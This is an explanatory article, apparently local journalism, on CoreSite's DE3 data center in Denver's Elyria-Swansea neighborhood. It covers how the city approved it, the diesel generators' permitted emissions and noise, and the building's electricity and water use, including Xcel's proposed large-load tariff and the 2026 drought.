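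CoreSite can fairly say that it spoke with the community before the site plan was final, though the law didn't require it to. But residents fairly object that the meetings came after the main features of the project were settled. Comments in June 2024 could still have changed the sidewalks or landscaping, and might have persuaded CoreSite to choose different equipment, but they could not have forced the city to reject a data center on the site. Earlier notice would have helped residents mainly by giving them more time to press the city council to change the zoning code.

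### What have officials admitted?

City officials have since said they should have had rules in place. "We did not do enough advance regulation," Kashmann told a council committee on March 31, 2026. In August, Watson said the "first burning concern" was how CoreSite could build without community meetings or a council vote.

The most direct apology came on May 18, when Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to neighbors for what she called "a misstep", as Denver7 reported. The council was holding a hearing before passing its moratorium, and neighbors had testified for more than two hours. Several members said they regretted that the city had allowed the data center, whose site plan staff had approved more than a year earlier. Councilmember Sarah Parady said she did not see how the city could "even consider allowing this".

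None of these officials said that staff had approved the building unlawfully. Kashmann and Watson blamed the lack of regulations, and Sandoval's "misstep" could refer to that or to the decision itself. Morey Wolfson, a former employee of the state utilities commission, said at the February meeting that he hoped the city would admit to "fast-tracking" the project. The approval was not especially fast, since at least 15 months passed between concept approval and site plan approval, but it included few public steps because the code required few.

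Denver's lack of specific rules for data centers was common in Colorado. Denver7 reported, citing city figures, that 71 percent of the state's cities had none in May 2026.

### What could the council have refused?

The council could have refused the tax break, and members might have used their votes to bargain for cleaner generators or a binding agreement with neighbors. That opportunity ended when CoreSite withdrew its request, and the company said it would build the first phase anyway.

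The council had no vote on the site plan or the building permits. If staff had rejected a code-compliant plan because council members disliked it, CoreSite could have sued and would probably have won.

The council could have changed the law first, however. About seven months passed between the committee meeting in August 2024 and the approval of the site plan. In 2026, officials passed a moratorium less than three months after announcing it. A moratorium in the fall of 2024 might have applied to DE3, depending on how the council treated applications already under review. Denver sometimes lets those continue under the old rules. When it changed its zoning code in February 2025, for example, it gave some pending applications a grace period.

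Stopping the project became much harder once CoreSite had permits and had started construction. American courts generally protect owners who have spent heavily while relying in good faith on a valid permit, and Data Center Dynamics put the expected cost of DE3 at more than $250 million. The council could still have tried to revoke the approval or buy out the owner, but the city would have risked a lawsuit or a very large bill.

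Espino also asked why the city was not discussing outright rejection of the second and third buildings. The council has more power over these because they have no building permits, so it can change the rules before CoreSite applies. But on May 4, 2026, two weeks before passing the moratorium, the council gave developers across Denver more time to use older site plans. Plans approved before 2026 now last 66 months instead of 30 if construction has not begun. For a plan approved in March 2025, that moves the deadline from September 2027 to September 2030, and CoreSite does not expect to start the other buildings before 2030. The extension may make no difference to CoreSite, since its work on DE3 may already have kept the plan for the whole campus valid. But if the city treats each building separately, the extra three years could spare the company from submitting a new site plan for DE4 and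 DE5.

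## How much could the diesel generators add to the air and the noise?

Denver approved the building, but the state regulates its diesel generators. In an ordinary year they will probably emit a few tons of nitrogen oxides, about as much as the traffic on several hundred feet of Interstate 70. A day-long power outage could add as much pollution as a year of testing. The generators will be loud when they run, but the cooling equipment is more likely to make constant noise.

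### Why data centers keep diesel engines

Diesel engines can take over from a data center's batteries within seconds. They burn fuel stored on site, so they don't depend on a gas pipeline.

Operators test their generators regularly because an engine that sits idle can fail to start. In its late-June *DE3 Construction Update* (2026), CoreSite told neighbors that each generator would first run briefly without producing power. Later, during commissioning, it would run for longer at the load it would carry in an emergency. CoreSite also said that DE3 had six generators so far and would have 14 when fully equipped. In April, Oldham had described 14 generators lining the building, a number that may have come from the permit.

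Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, mostly soot, that are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. It also contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react. NOx can cause or worsen respiratory and cardiovascular disease, according to The Daily Reporter (2026), a Wisconsin newspaper. NOx also reacts with organic vapors in sunlight to form ozone, but this takes time, and fresh exhaust destroys some ozone near the source. DE3's NOx will therefore add more to smog across the region than to ozone on Race Street, while the soot and nitrogen dioxide will affect neighbors directly.

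The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has classified diesel exhaust as "carcinogenic to humans" since 2012. Much of the evidence came from workers, such as underground miners, who breathed the exhaust for years and had higher rates of lung cancer. The classification means the agency is confident that diesel exhaust can cause cancer, but it does not measure the risk from a given dose. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are in the same category, though smoking is far more dangerous. The added risk for someone who lives beside DE3 depends on how much exhaust reaches them and for how many years. Occasional generator runs should add much less to their lifetime dose than daily traffic on a nearby highway.

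### What the state permit allows

The permit from the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division rates each of the 14 engines at 5,040 horsepower, or about 3.76 MW of mechanical power. Together they could produce about 53 MW, nearly three times what the servers can use. Cooling and spare capacity account for some of the difference, but most of the engines will probably run well below full power in an outage.

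| | Limit in the permit |
|---|---|
| Running time for each engine, including emergencies | 500 hours a year |
| Non-emergency running time for each engine | 25 hours a year |
| Engines running at once, outside emergencies | 2 |
| Time of day, outside emergencies | 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| Diesel fuel, all engines | 181,679 gallons a year |
| Nitrogen oxides, all engines | 24.9 tons a year |
| Carbon monoxide, all engines | 9.7 tons a year |
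| Volatile organic compounds, all engines | 3.7 tons a year |

Oldham reported that the permit allows only two engines to run simultaneously, but that limit covers only non-emergency use. In an emergency such as an outage, CoreSite may run all 14 engines. Two could produce about 7.5 MW, far too little for the 18 MW building.

CoreSite would reach the fuel limit before the 500-hour limit. At full power each engine burns 241.8 gallons an hour, so 14 engines would use the year's allowance of 181,679 gallons in about 54 hours. The division appears to have worked backward from NOx to set the fuel limit, because burning that much fuel at the manufacturer's full-power emission rate would produce 24.9 tons. The permit also requires the whole facility to emit less than 25 tons of NOx a year. That makes DE3 a "synthetic minor source", meaning it could pollute enough to need a stricter permit, but CoreSite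 has accepted enforceable limits to avoid one.

The permit has no tonnage limit for particles, probably because the expected amount is small. Its fuel limit indirectly caps soot at roughly 1,250 pounds a year if the engines meet their federal standard. But diesel soot is the pollutant for which GES stands out most in national data, while the permit's strictest limits are for a pollutant that matters mainly because of the region's ozone.

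CoreSite must calculate the engines' emissions every month from their running hours and the manufacturer's figures. The permit does not require anyone to measure the NOx or soot in the exhaust of the original engines. The only test it requires is a visual one within 180 days of startup, in which an observer must watch each engine's exhaust for six minutes and judge how much light it blocks. The limit is 20 percent in normal operation.

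The permit also bars CoreSite from using these engines to save money on electricity or sell power to the grid. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told CPR News that some data centers elsewhere have asked to run their generators when demand strains the grid. In 2025 the EPA determined that backup generators could run up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies under a financial arrangement with another company, according to *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff. Before using DE3's generators in these ways, CoreSite would have to file a new notice with the state and meet the much stricter Tier 4 standard.

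### How often will they run?

CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told Oldham that the generators should run for less than 50 hours a year, and that those at the company's other Denver sites averaged "as few as 10". In its answers to residents, CoreSite repeated the figure of 10 hours and said the permit limits testing to 25. These numbers are compatible if the 50 hours include an allowance for outages. However, "as few as 10" sounds like the lowest average among several sites or years, so 10 hours is more plausible for a good year than for a typical one.

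These figures are hours per engine. CoreSite can test no more than two engines at a time, so running 14 engines for 25 hours each would take at least 175 hours, or 350 if it tests them one at a time. Even at 10 hours per engine, neighbors could have a generator running nearby for 70 to 140 hours a year. The daytime rule protects their sleep, but it also means the tests happen when the clinic is open and children use the park.

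Outages are harder to predict. CoreSite told residents it expects reliable power from Xcel, but the US Department of Energy has warned that blackouts could become far more frequent by 2030 unless the country keeps more fossil fuel plants open and builds new ones. Heat waves strain the grid and help ozone form, so the generators could run longest on days when the air is already bad. In a regional blackout, other data centers and hospitals would run their generators too.

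### How many tons is that?

A standard formula gives a first estimate:

emissions = number of engines × rated power × hours × emission rate

DE3's engines meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which allows, per kilowatt-hour, 6.4 grams of NOx and unburned hydrocarbons combined and 0.20 grams of particles. The permit lists the particle limit as 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour, which appears to be the federal figure of 0.15 rounded up. Tier 4 allows 0.67 grams of NOx and 0.03 grams of particles per kilowatt-hour for generator engines of this size. New engines that run routinely must meet Tier 4, but federal rules let emergency engines meet Tier 2 because they run so little. Most backup generators at US data centers are Tier 2, according to a report by the nonprofit Better Data Center Project that Oldham cited.

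If all 14 engines ran at 3,758 kilowatts for 25 hours of testing, they would generate 1.32 million kilowatt-hours. At the combined limit of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 8.4 million grams, or 9.3 US tons. The table applies the same method to three cases, assuming that every engine runs at full power and counting the whole combined limit as NOx.

| | NOx, Tier 2 | NOx, Tier 4 | Particles, Tier 2 | Particles, Tier 4 |
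|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with 10 hours per engine | 3.7 tons | 0.4 tons | 230 lb | 35 lb |
| Year with 25 hours per engine | 9.3 tons | 1.0 ton | 580 lb | 87 lb |
| 24-hour outage, all engines | 8.9 tons | 0.9 tons | 560 lb | 84 lb |

Emissions depend heavily on how hard the engines run. Federal standards apply to an average over several power levels, and these engines emit much more NOx near full power. By the manufacturer's figures in the permit, one engine emits about 66 pounds of NOx an hour at full power and 30 pounds at three-quarters power. The full-power rate would raise the 25-hour total to 11.6 tons. Where maintenance rules allow it, CoreSite could cut NOx from testing by more than half by running the engines at three-quarters power.

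The outage figure in the table is too high for the same reason. DE3 would need roughly 20 MW with its servers and cooling at their design load, so 14 engines could run at half power or less. At half power, they would emit about 3.7 tons of NOx in 24 hours. The total would be lower now because only six engines are installed and the building has few tenants.

They would also burn about 46,000 gallons of diesel, a quarter of the annual allowance. For the first 12 months of operation, the permit adds a monthly limit of 15,431 gallons, with no stated exception for emergencies. A long outage in a busy building that year would put CoreSite in violation unless the state excused it.

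On paper, Tier 4 engines would cut NOx by about 90 percent and particles by 85 percent. The usual way to reduce NOx is selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst. The catalyst works poorly until it is hot, so NOx would fall less during short tests at low power than the table suggests. It would fall most during a long outage, when DE3 would emit the most in a day.

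EdgeConneX, another data center company in the Denver area, wants to add 19 diesel engines at its Douglas County campus, 15 of them with selective catalytic reduction, according to the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's public notice *EdgeConneX, Inc* (2026). The controls may be meant to keep a larger site under the state's NOx limits rather than to protect particular neighbors, but the proposal shows that a local operator considers them practical for emergency generators.

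### Comparing DE3 with the highway

If the 200,000 vehicles a day on I-70 emit an average of 0.4 grams of NOx per mile, a reasonable figure for American traffic with some heavy trucks, each mile of highway produces about 32 tons a year. If each engine at DE3 ran 10 hours a year, the data center would add as much NOx as 600 feet of I-70. At 25 hours, it would add as much as about three-tenths of a mile. The Suncor refinery, which operates all year, emits far more NOx than DE3's permit allows.

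The comparison is very different over a single day. A mile of I-70 emits about 176 pounds of NOx in 24 hours. A day-long outage with DE3 at its design load would produce as much NOx as 40 miles of the highway does in that time, all from one site across the street from apartments. Erick Bromfield, a CoreSite vice president, told a council committee in 2024 that the company's data centers are not very different from a big office building "99% of the time". That is a fair description of their exhaust on most days, but the other 1% amounts to 88 hours a year, which is more than the generators are likely to run.

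CoreSite also tells residents that data centers have "very minimal air quality impact". The annual figures roughly support that for the city as a whole, but the emission peaks during generator tests and outages matter more to the people next door.

### How much exhaust would reach the neighbors?

CoreSite's Ruszkowski told Oldham that the generators are "positioned toward the center of the facility" to reduce exposure at the fence line. In the earlier CPR News report, Ruszkowski said they face inward and that the company had considered wind studies, noise and appearance. They are also just yards from the senior housing. Both can be true, because the middle of a three-building campus may still be close to one of its neighbors.

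Facing the generators inward should help more with noise than with exhaust, because a large building blocks sound but wind can carry exhaust over it. The permit requires stacks at least 46.75 feet tall for half the engines and 50.75 feet for the others, which is probably no taller than a three-story data center. Wind flowing over a building can pull the exhaust from such short stacks down toward the ground. Taller stacks would disperse it better, though neighbors might not like how they look.

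CoreSite submitted an air quality model with its application. The permit requires the company to fence the public out of an area that the model excluded. The limits on testing may well come from the same model, since running two engines in daylight produces much lower peaks than running 14. Because emergencies are rare and unpredictable, American regulators often leave them out of such models. If Colorado did that here, the model would support the claim that tests meet air standards but would not show what neighbors would breathe during a blackout.

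The Daily Reporter found that almost 550 people commented on one data center's permit in Wisconsin, and nearly all wanted a more thorough review. The state's natural resources department had made a preliminary finding that the emissions would stay within air quality standards, but environmental advocates argued that its policies for backup generators obscured the health risks. In Denver, modeling DE3's emissions with all the necessary engines running, in several kinds of weather, would show whether they would stay within air quality standards.

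### The estimate of 600,000 asthma cases

Oldham reported that pollution associated with US data centers could contribute to about 600,000 asthma cases a year and more than $20 billion in public health costs by 2028. The figures come from *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 study by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at UC Riverside and Caltech. CPR News gave the year for the costs as 2030, but the legislative memorandum quotes 2028 from the study. The researchers probably changed the date in a later version.

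The study adds up pollution from the power plants that supply data centers and from the manufacture of computer chips, as well as from backup generators. The researchers used an EPA model to estimate how those emissions change fine-particle levels in each US county. They then used published risk rates to calculate the resulting illnesses and deaths, and assigned each a dollar value.

The 600,000 asthma cases the study predicts are episodes, such as a day when someone needs an inhaler, rather than new patients, so one person can account for many of them. Vilonen and colleagues use the more accurate term "asthma symptom cases". The $20 billion mostly reflects the value placed on premature deaths, not medical bills. The study estimates about 1,300 of these deaths a year, and American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

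Google, Microsoft and Meta have said the study exaggerates how much data centers use their generators and ignores the companies' investments in renewable energy. Ren replied that solar and wind investments can't offset local pollution. Ren is right about generators, since a wind farm elsewhere doesn't reduce the exhaust from a diesel engine in Denver. The companies' point about running time is reasonable, but the study's Virginia estimate counted only a tenth of the emissions that the generators' permits allowed. A tenth of DE3's limit would be 2.5 tons of NOx, less than the 3.7 tons calculated above for 10 hours at full power, so the same assumption would not exaggerate DE3's emissions by much, if at all.

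The national figures can't be scaled down to one building by dividing them by about 4,000, the legislative memorandum's count of US data centers. That would give each center 150 asthma episodes and $5 million in costs, but much of the harm occurs near power plants, and how much a plant pollutes depends on its fuel. A county-level model is also too coarse, because it gives all of Denver one pollution level and can't distinguish the senior housing beside the generators from a house ten miles away.

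The memorandum makes more cautious claims about local effects. It reports good evidence that air pollution raises rates of heart and lung disease and premature death, but says that long-term health in communities with data centers needs more research. It lists several ways to reduce the harm in the meantime, including using batteries or fuel cells instead of diesel, reporting emissions publicly and building in less populated areas. Ren also favors keeping data centers away from vulnerable communities. DE3's location is already settled, which leaves cleaner backup power and public reporting.

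### Noise

In their February proposal to CoreSite, residents predicted "constant noise" from the campus, according to El Semanario (2026). The generators won't make constant noise, but the cooling system could, because data centers run cooling equipment day and night. The state permit lists five cooling towers at DE3, and cooling towers make noise from their fans and from falling water.

DE3's design may make it quieter than many data centers. Rick Neitzel, a professor of environmental health at the University of Michigan, told Lancaster Online that people have reported annoyance and disturbed sleep, particularly near data centers cooled with air instead of water. Air-cooled buildings often need rows of large outdoor fans. Neitzel said that long exposure to enough noise can contribute to high blood pressure and stroke.

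Measurements from other places are limited. In Virginia's Data Center Alley, researchers cited in the legislative memorandum recorded average afternoon levels of 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels two miles away. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, the 5.7-decibel difference means nearly four times the sound energy, which most people would hear as about 50% louder. Both readings are surprisingly low for an outdoor afternoon, when a quiet suburb might measure 45 decibels. The instruments may have captured only part of the sound, so the difference is more useful than the absolute levels.

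The memorandum also cites evidence that long exposure to low-frequency sound (below 200 hertz) can harm well-being and reasoning. Low-frequency sound passes through walls and windows more easily than higher-pitched sound, so a hum can be more noticeable indoors than expected from its volume.

Noise limits may not capture that hum. Colorado's noise law sets a limit of 55 decibels by day and 50 at night in residential zones, and 80 and 75 in industrial zones. Denver enforces its own ordinance, which has similar limits for homes. DE3 stands on industrial land across from apartments, so the amount of noise it can legally make depends greatly on whether an inspector applies the industrial or the residential limit. Both sets of limits use A-weighted decibels, which imitate human hearing at moderate volumes and heavily discount low frequencies, so a building can comply and still keep people awake.

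In Ohio, noise from data centers built since 2013 has reduced the value of 180,000 residential properties by an average of $1,000 each, according to an estimate in Scioto Analysis' *Noise Pollution from Data Centers* (2026). The total loss could be from $95 million to $650 million, depending on how loud the data centers are. Most households in Elyria-Swansea rent, so a loss in property values would be a poor measure of how the noise affects them.

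By summer, some DE3 neighbors had begun to complain of low-frequency generator noise, according to City Cast Denver's podcast episode *The Data Center Being Built in Elyria-Swansea is Getting Loud* (July 29, 2026). CoreSite had announced its generator tests about a month earlier, so commissioning is a likely cause. If so, the generator noise should become occasional once commissioning is finished, while noise from the cooling towers will grow as tenants move in.

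Nobody appears to have published decibel readings from the site. City Cast Denver reported that a local science teacher received a grant to study the noise. Highways and trains already make the area loud, so without readings from before DE3 opens, it will be hard to tell how much of the sound comes from the data center. The teacher would need to record low frequencies separately, day and night, and note when CoreSite runs its generators.

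## How much electricity and water will it use, and could neighbors' bills rise?

CoreSite expects DE3 to use an average of 115,000 gallons of water a day, mostly in its cooling towers. The servers will be able to draw 18 MW of electricity. Both amounts are large for one building but small for the utilities that supply it, so DE3 alone is unlikely to add more than a few dollars a year to anyone's bills. Much bigger data centers could raise electric bills noticeably, and Colorado regulators have not decided who will pay for the power plants those centers need.

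### Is it bigger than the airport?

Denver7 reported in 2025 that CoreSite's campus could use up to 75 MW, compared with about 45 MW for Denver International Airport. That figure covers three buildings, two of which CoreSite may never build. DE3 by itself will use less than half as much power as the airport.

| | Power | Compared with the airport | Electricity in a year at that power |
|---|---|---|---|
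| DE3, servers only, at capacity | 18 MW | 40% | 157,680 MWh |
| DE3 with cooling, at capacity | about 20 MW | 44% | 175,000 MWh |
| DE3 with cooling, at half load | about 10 MW | 22% | 88,000 MWh |
| Full campus, CoreSite's figure | 66 MW | 147% | 578,000 MWh |
| Full campus, highest reported figure | 75 MW | 167% | 657,000 MWh |

Denver7 did not specify whether 45 MW is the airport's peak or its average. If it is the peak, the fair comparison is with DE3's full capacity, but if it is the average, half that capacity is a fairer comparison, because CoreSite says its data centers use about half their design power on average.

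Cooling equipment adds to the load. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a building's total power divided by the power its servers use. CoreSite's figures for the campus, 66 MW in total and 60 MW for servers, imply a PUE of 1.1, which the table also applies to DE3. That would be very efficient for a building with many tenants. At a more ordinary 1.3, DE3 would draw about 23 MW at capacity, still only half the airport's figure.

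Empty space lowers the load, since unrented racks use no power. But cooling power doesn't fall in proportion, because some pumps and fans must run however many tenants there are, so DE3's PUE will probably be worst in the first year or two.

Reporters have converted 18 MW into very different numbers of households. Plautz's figure of nearly 20,000 implies about 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year per household, close to the Colorado average. Oldham's figure of up to 12,000 homes implies about 13,000 kilowatt-hours each, more than the average American home uses. Plautz's figure is therefore better for Denver, but it applies only if the building is full and runs at capacity all year. At half load, DE3 would use about as much electricity as 11,000 Colorado households.

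### How a new customer can raise or lower other people's rates

Xcel is a regulated monopoly in Denver, so the Colorado Public Utilities Commission decides what it may charge. The commission adds up the cost of running the system, including a profit on the money Xcel has invested in power plants and lines. It divides that total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and then sets rates that should bring in each class's share. In simplified form:

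average rate = total cost ÷ electricity sold

A new customer increases both the utility's costs and its sales. If the system has spare capacity, sales grow faster than costs and the average rate falls. If Xcel must build expensive power plants and lines, costs can grow faster than sales, which raises the average rate. The following example uses invented round numbers for a utility roughly the size of Xcel's Colorado business.

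| | Total cost | Electricity sold | Average rate per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data centers | $3.0 billion | 30 million MWh | 10.0 cents |
| Data centers use spare capacity | $3.2 billion | 33 million MWh | 9.7 cents |
| Data centers need new plants and lines | $3.5 billion | 33 million MWh | 10.6 cents |
| Utility builds the plants, but half the demand arrives | $3.5 billion | 31.5 million MWh | 11.1 cents |

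Regulators worry most about the last row. A power plant that runs half the time costs nearly as much to own as one that runs constantly. Utilities use the term "stranded cost" for an investment they can no longer recover as planned. According to one definition quoted in the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026), the utility will try to recover such costs from its remaining customers.

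Who pays also depends on how the commission divides the total cost among customers. Under traditional rate setting, everyone's bills help pay for new plants and lines. If the commission puts data centers in their own class and charges them for the plants built to serve them, household rates can stay about the same even when the average rate rises. The division is never exact, because power from all the plants flows through the same grid and a new line often serves both old and new customers.

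Data centers have already raised costs elsewhere. Vilonen and colleagues cite the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, who named data center growth as the main reason for high prices in PJM's market for future generating capacity. Colorado is outside PJM, and its state commission decides how Xcel recovers its costs from Denver households. Colorado regulators therefore have more control over who pays for new power plants, though this doesn't reduce the cost of building them.

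### Xcel's forecast

The Colorado Sun reported in April 2026 that Xcel expects large loads to account for about two-thirds of its new electricity demand in Colorado and says it will need 950 MW of new generation to serve them over the next five years. Xcel defines a large load as a customer needing at least 50 MW. DE3 needs much less than that, so it is part of the other third, though accounts of DE3 often mention the large-load forecast.

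The forecast is also uncertain because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. In one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel for 4,000 MW, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500 MW. Each figure is several times the 950 MW that Xcel now expects to need.

Xcel also has a financial reason to plan for growth, since it earns a return on what it builds. It plans to invest $60 billion from 2026 to 2030 across all the states it serves, and it sees a possible $10 billion more, including plants and lines for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year*). Regulators therefore have good reason to check its forecast, though this incentive doesn't make the forecast wrong.

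The Colorado commission has been cautious so far. Xcel wanted up to 14,000 MW of new power plants, costing $22 billion. In August 2025 the commission approved a plan for a little over 6,000 MW, which could still cost customers billions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Colorado state regulators set guidelines for Xcel to grow power grid*. Some of that capacity will replace coal plants and serve electric cars and home heating rather than data centers.

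### The proposed rules for large customers

The commission also ordered Xcel to write a large-load tariff, a published set of prices and contract terms for its biggest customers. Xcel filed its proposal on April 2, 2026. Customers under the tariff would have to:

- sign a contract for at least 15 years
- pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it
- pay for the new generation they require and for the lines that connect them to the grid
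- provide a security deposit equal to six months of operations
- pay all the remaining minimum monthly bills if they leave early

These terms address both ways that costs can shift to households, with charges for plants and lines to cover the cost of growth and minimum payments to cover the risk that the expected demand never arrives. Xcel would also count a data center in its forecasts only after the developer had signed contracts and shown that it controlled the site. Joseph Pereira, director of the state's consumer advocate office, called the proposal "a good framework", and Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG wanted the commission to check Xcel's math.

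Montalbano argues in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers* that overly strict terms could push data centers to bypass the grid altogether, and other customers would then lose their contribution to its fixed costs. That loss would hurt other customers only if the data centers would have paid more than they cost to serve. They would not be worse off without a data center that needed a new power plant and didn't cover its cost.

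The Colorado Public Utilities Commission suspended the tariff in April to examine it. Its *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) admitted 21 parties besides Xcel in June, including Google, the Data Center Coalition and the environmental justice group GreenLatinos. Denver also joined, concerned about costs shifting to existing customers and about its climate policies. The commission wanted the evidentiary hearing to finish by October 28. It does not appear to have announced a final decision by early December, but state limits on how long it can suspend a tariff suggest one is due around the start of January 2027.

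Regulators elsewhere face the same problem. In May, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved safeguards covering Xcel's very large customers there, under a state law that makes those customers pay the full costs they create. In September, the US House passed a bipartisan bill to make AI data centers pay more of the cost of energy infrastructure, according to Scripps News' *Congress moves to shield consumers from AI data center power bills* (2026).

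### Would the tariff apply to CoreSite?

Colorado's tariff will almost certainly not apply to DE3. The building is too small, and the tariff covers only customers who apply for new or expanded service after it takes effect. Large-load customers must also connect to high-voltage transmission lines, but DE3 gets its power at 13,200 volts from the local distribution system.

DE4 and DE5 could also be exempt from the tariff. Under Xcel's proposal, the tariff would apply to new customers that need at least 50 MW, but to existing customers only if they add at least 50 MW, according to the *Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez* (2026), filed for two clean-energy nonprofits. The testimony gives the example of a customer that grows from 30 to 60 MW and stays exempt. If DE3 needs 20 MW and CoreSite's whole campus needs 66 MW, the other two buildings would add 46 MW, just under the threshold.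 A new customer that built the same campus all at once would be subject to the tariff.

Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* leaves some doubt about this. It says the tariff might also cover some smaller new customers that need at least 20 MW, which might include DE4 and DE5 if Xcel treated them as new customers. The expansion would also exceed 50 MW if the campus reached 75 MW, the highest estimate.

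Squires Lopez proposes lowering the threshold to 20 MW and counting all of a customer's load, including what it used before the tariff took effect. According to the testimony, Xcel has acknowledged that 50 MW is an administrative line with no engineering basis. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, proposed in April 2026 that computing facilities on high-voltage lines should have to register with it at 20 MW. That proposal concerns reliability, not rates, so it only modestly supports using 20 MW in the tariff. The argument for counting existing load is stronger, since a campus puts the same demand on the grid whether its owner builds it in one phase or three.

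### Can CoreSite promise that consumers won't be affected?

CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told Oldham that DE3's use of power and water would not affect consumers because the company had ensured an adequate supply with the utilities. Even with an adequate supply, however, customers may still have to pay for the plants that provide it. Xcel wants to spend at least $77 million to shore up its generating capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Best, 2026, *Xcel Energy's worries about short-term resource adequacy*), the years when DE3's first tenants are likely to move in.

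The claim is nearly true for DE3 anyway, because the building is so small compared with Xcel's system. Xcel's request for 14,000 MW at $22 billion works out to about $1.6 million per megawatt. At that price, 20 MW for DE3 would cost $31 million, or about $20 for each of Xcel's 1.6 million Colorado customers. Utilities recover such investments over decades, at a yearly cost of perhaps 10 percent of the investment, so each customer would pay about $2 a year. Wind and solar farms don't produce power on demand, so replacing one megawatt of steady supply can take two or three megawatts of them, which could raise the figure to $6 a year. These estimates leave out CoreSite's own electric bills, which will cover much of the cost, and possibly all of it.

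By the same method, 950 MW of generation for the large loads in Xcel's forecast would cost about $1.5 billion, or $93 a year for each customer if the data centers paid nothing. Households would pay less than that average because they use less electricity than businesses, but the amount would still matter to a low-income family. CoreSite's promise is reasonable for one 18 MW building but would not be for the whole industry without something like the large-load tariff.

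Neighbors' electric bills may well rise for other reasons. In November 2025 Xcel asked for $356 million more a year, which would have added $9.94 a month to the average household bill. Xcel, the commission's staff and large corporate customers later agreed on $225 million, which the state's consumer advocate called the largest increase in Colorado history, according to Jaffe (2026). If households paid the same share as in the original request, that would add about $6.30 a month, at least ten times the most that DE3 could plausibly add. As many as a third of Xcel's customers could qualify for help with their bills under a plan the company has proposed, according to *Xcel rate hike may leave more people struggling to pay bills* (Jaffe, 2026). Elyria-Swansea probably has more than its share of those customers.

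A resident who compares bills from before and after DE3 opens will therefore learn very little about its effect. Neuman (2026) writes in *AI data centers* that even nationally, it is difficult to work out how much households pay because of data centers. The commission's rate cases are more useful, because Xcel has to justify in them what it built and for whom.

### How much water does cooling take?

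Evaporation removes heat because water must absorb a lot of energy to turn into vapor. Each gallon that evaporates from a cooling tower carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Evaporative cooling suits Denver because water evaporates readily in dry air, so a tower can cool its water well below the outdoor temperature on a summer afternoon.

When the water evaporates, its minerals stay behind and would eventually coat the pipes, so operators drain some of the remaining water to the sewer. CoreSite recirculates water where it can, but a tower always needs fresh water to replace what evaporates and what is drained.

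DE3 will use 230,000 gallons of water a day at peak, twice its expected average. Both numbers are plausible. Removing 18 MW of heat by evaporation alone takes about 170,000 gallons a day. CoreSite estimates that evaporation accounts for 75 percent of the building's water use, which would put the total at about 226,000 gallons. The peak is therefore what the building would use with its servers at full load on a warm day, and the average is what it would use at about half capacity. If tenants kept their servers busy all the time, average use could come much closer to the peak.

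At 115,000 gallons a day, DE3 would use about 42 million gallons a year, or 129 acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough to cover an acre one foot deep. If DE3 used its peak amount every day, it would use 258 acre-feet a year.

In February 2026, CoreSite gave The Denver Post a much higher figure of up to 805,000 gallons a day, which Vilonen and colleagues repeat. This is almost certainly the peak for all three buildings, since it is exactly three and a half times DE3's peak and the campus would have a little over three times DE3's server capacity. If its use averaged half the peak, the full campus would use about 450 acre-feet a year.

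Denver Water serves about 1.5 million people and delivers roughly 200,000 acre-feet in a typical year. DE3 is expected to use less than 0.1 percent of that, and the campus would use about 0.2 percent. Neither is likely to raise household water rates noticeably.

### The 2026 drought

DE3 will open during a serious drought. Cole's *Colorado killed its only data center water bills* reports that Denver Water's reservoirs were 79 percent full on May 11, 2026, compared with an average of 85 percent. That month the utility began draining Antero Reservoir for the first time since 2002 and moving the water to Cheesman Reservoir, where less of it would evaporate. Nathan Elder, who manages the utility's water supply, expected this drought to be much worse than the one in 2002.

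Moving the water would save enough to supply 15,000 to 20,000 households for a year. If each household uses about a third of an acre-foot, that is at least 5,000 acre-feet, or about 40 times DE3's annual use. DE3's use is therefore too small to determine whether Denver gets through a drought.

But the data center's water use is hard to cut. In a dry year, cities save water mainly by restricting lawn watering, since grass can go brown for a summer. A data center can't stop cooling its servers, and it needs the most water on hot days, when other demand is also high. Each large customer like this slightly shrinks the share of water use that a city can cut in an emergency. Residents who have to let their gardens dry out may also find it unfair that the building across the street doesn't have to cut back, even if the savings would be small.

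### What happens to the water that evaporates?

Denver can't count on getting back the water that evaporates from DE3. Water vapor typically stays in the air for more than a week, and the prevailing winds carry it east over the plains. Denver Water collects its supply in the mountains to the west and southwest, so most of the vapor will fall as rain or snow far outside that area. CoreSite tells residents that the evaporated water "returns to the natural water cycle in the form of precipitation," which is true of all evaporated water.

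Water managers call this consumptive use because it removes water from the local system. At DE3 it would be about 86,000 gallons a day, or 97 acre-feet a year. The other 25 percent will go to the sewer, and after treatment it can return to the South Platte River for use downstream. Denver Water told Cole in April that it did not know what share of the project's water would evaporate. CoreSite's figure of 75 percent is normal for cooling towers, but the utility's answer suggests that nobody had independently confirmed it.

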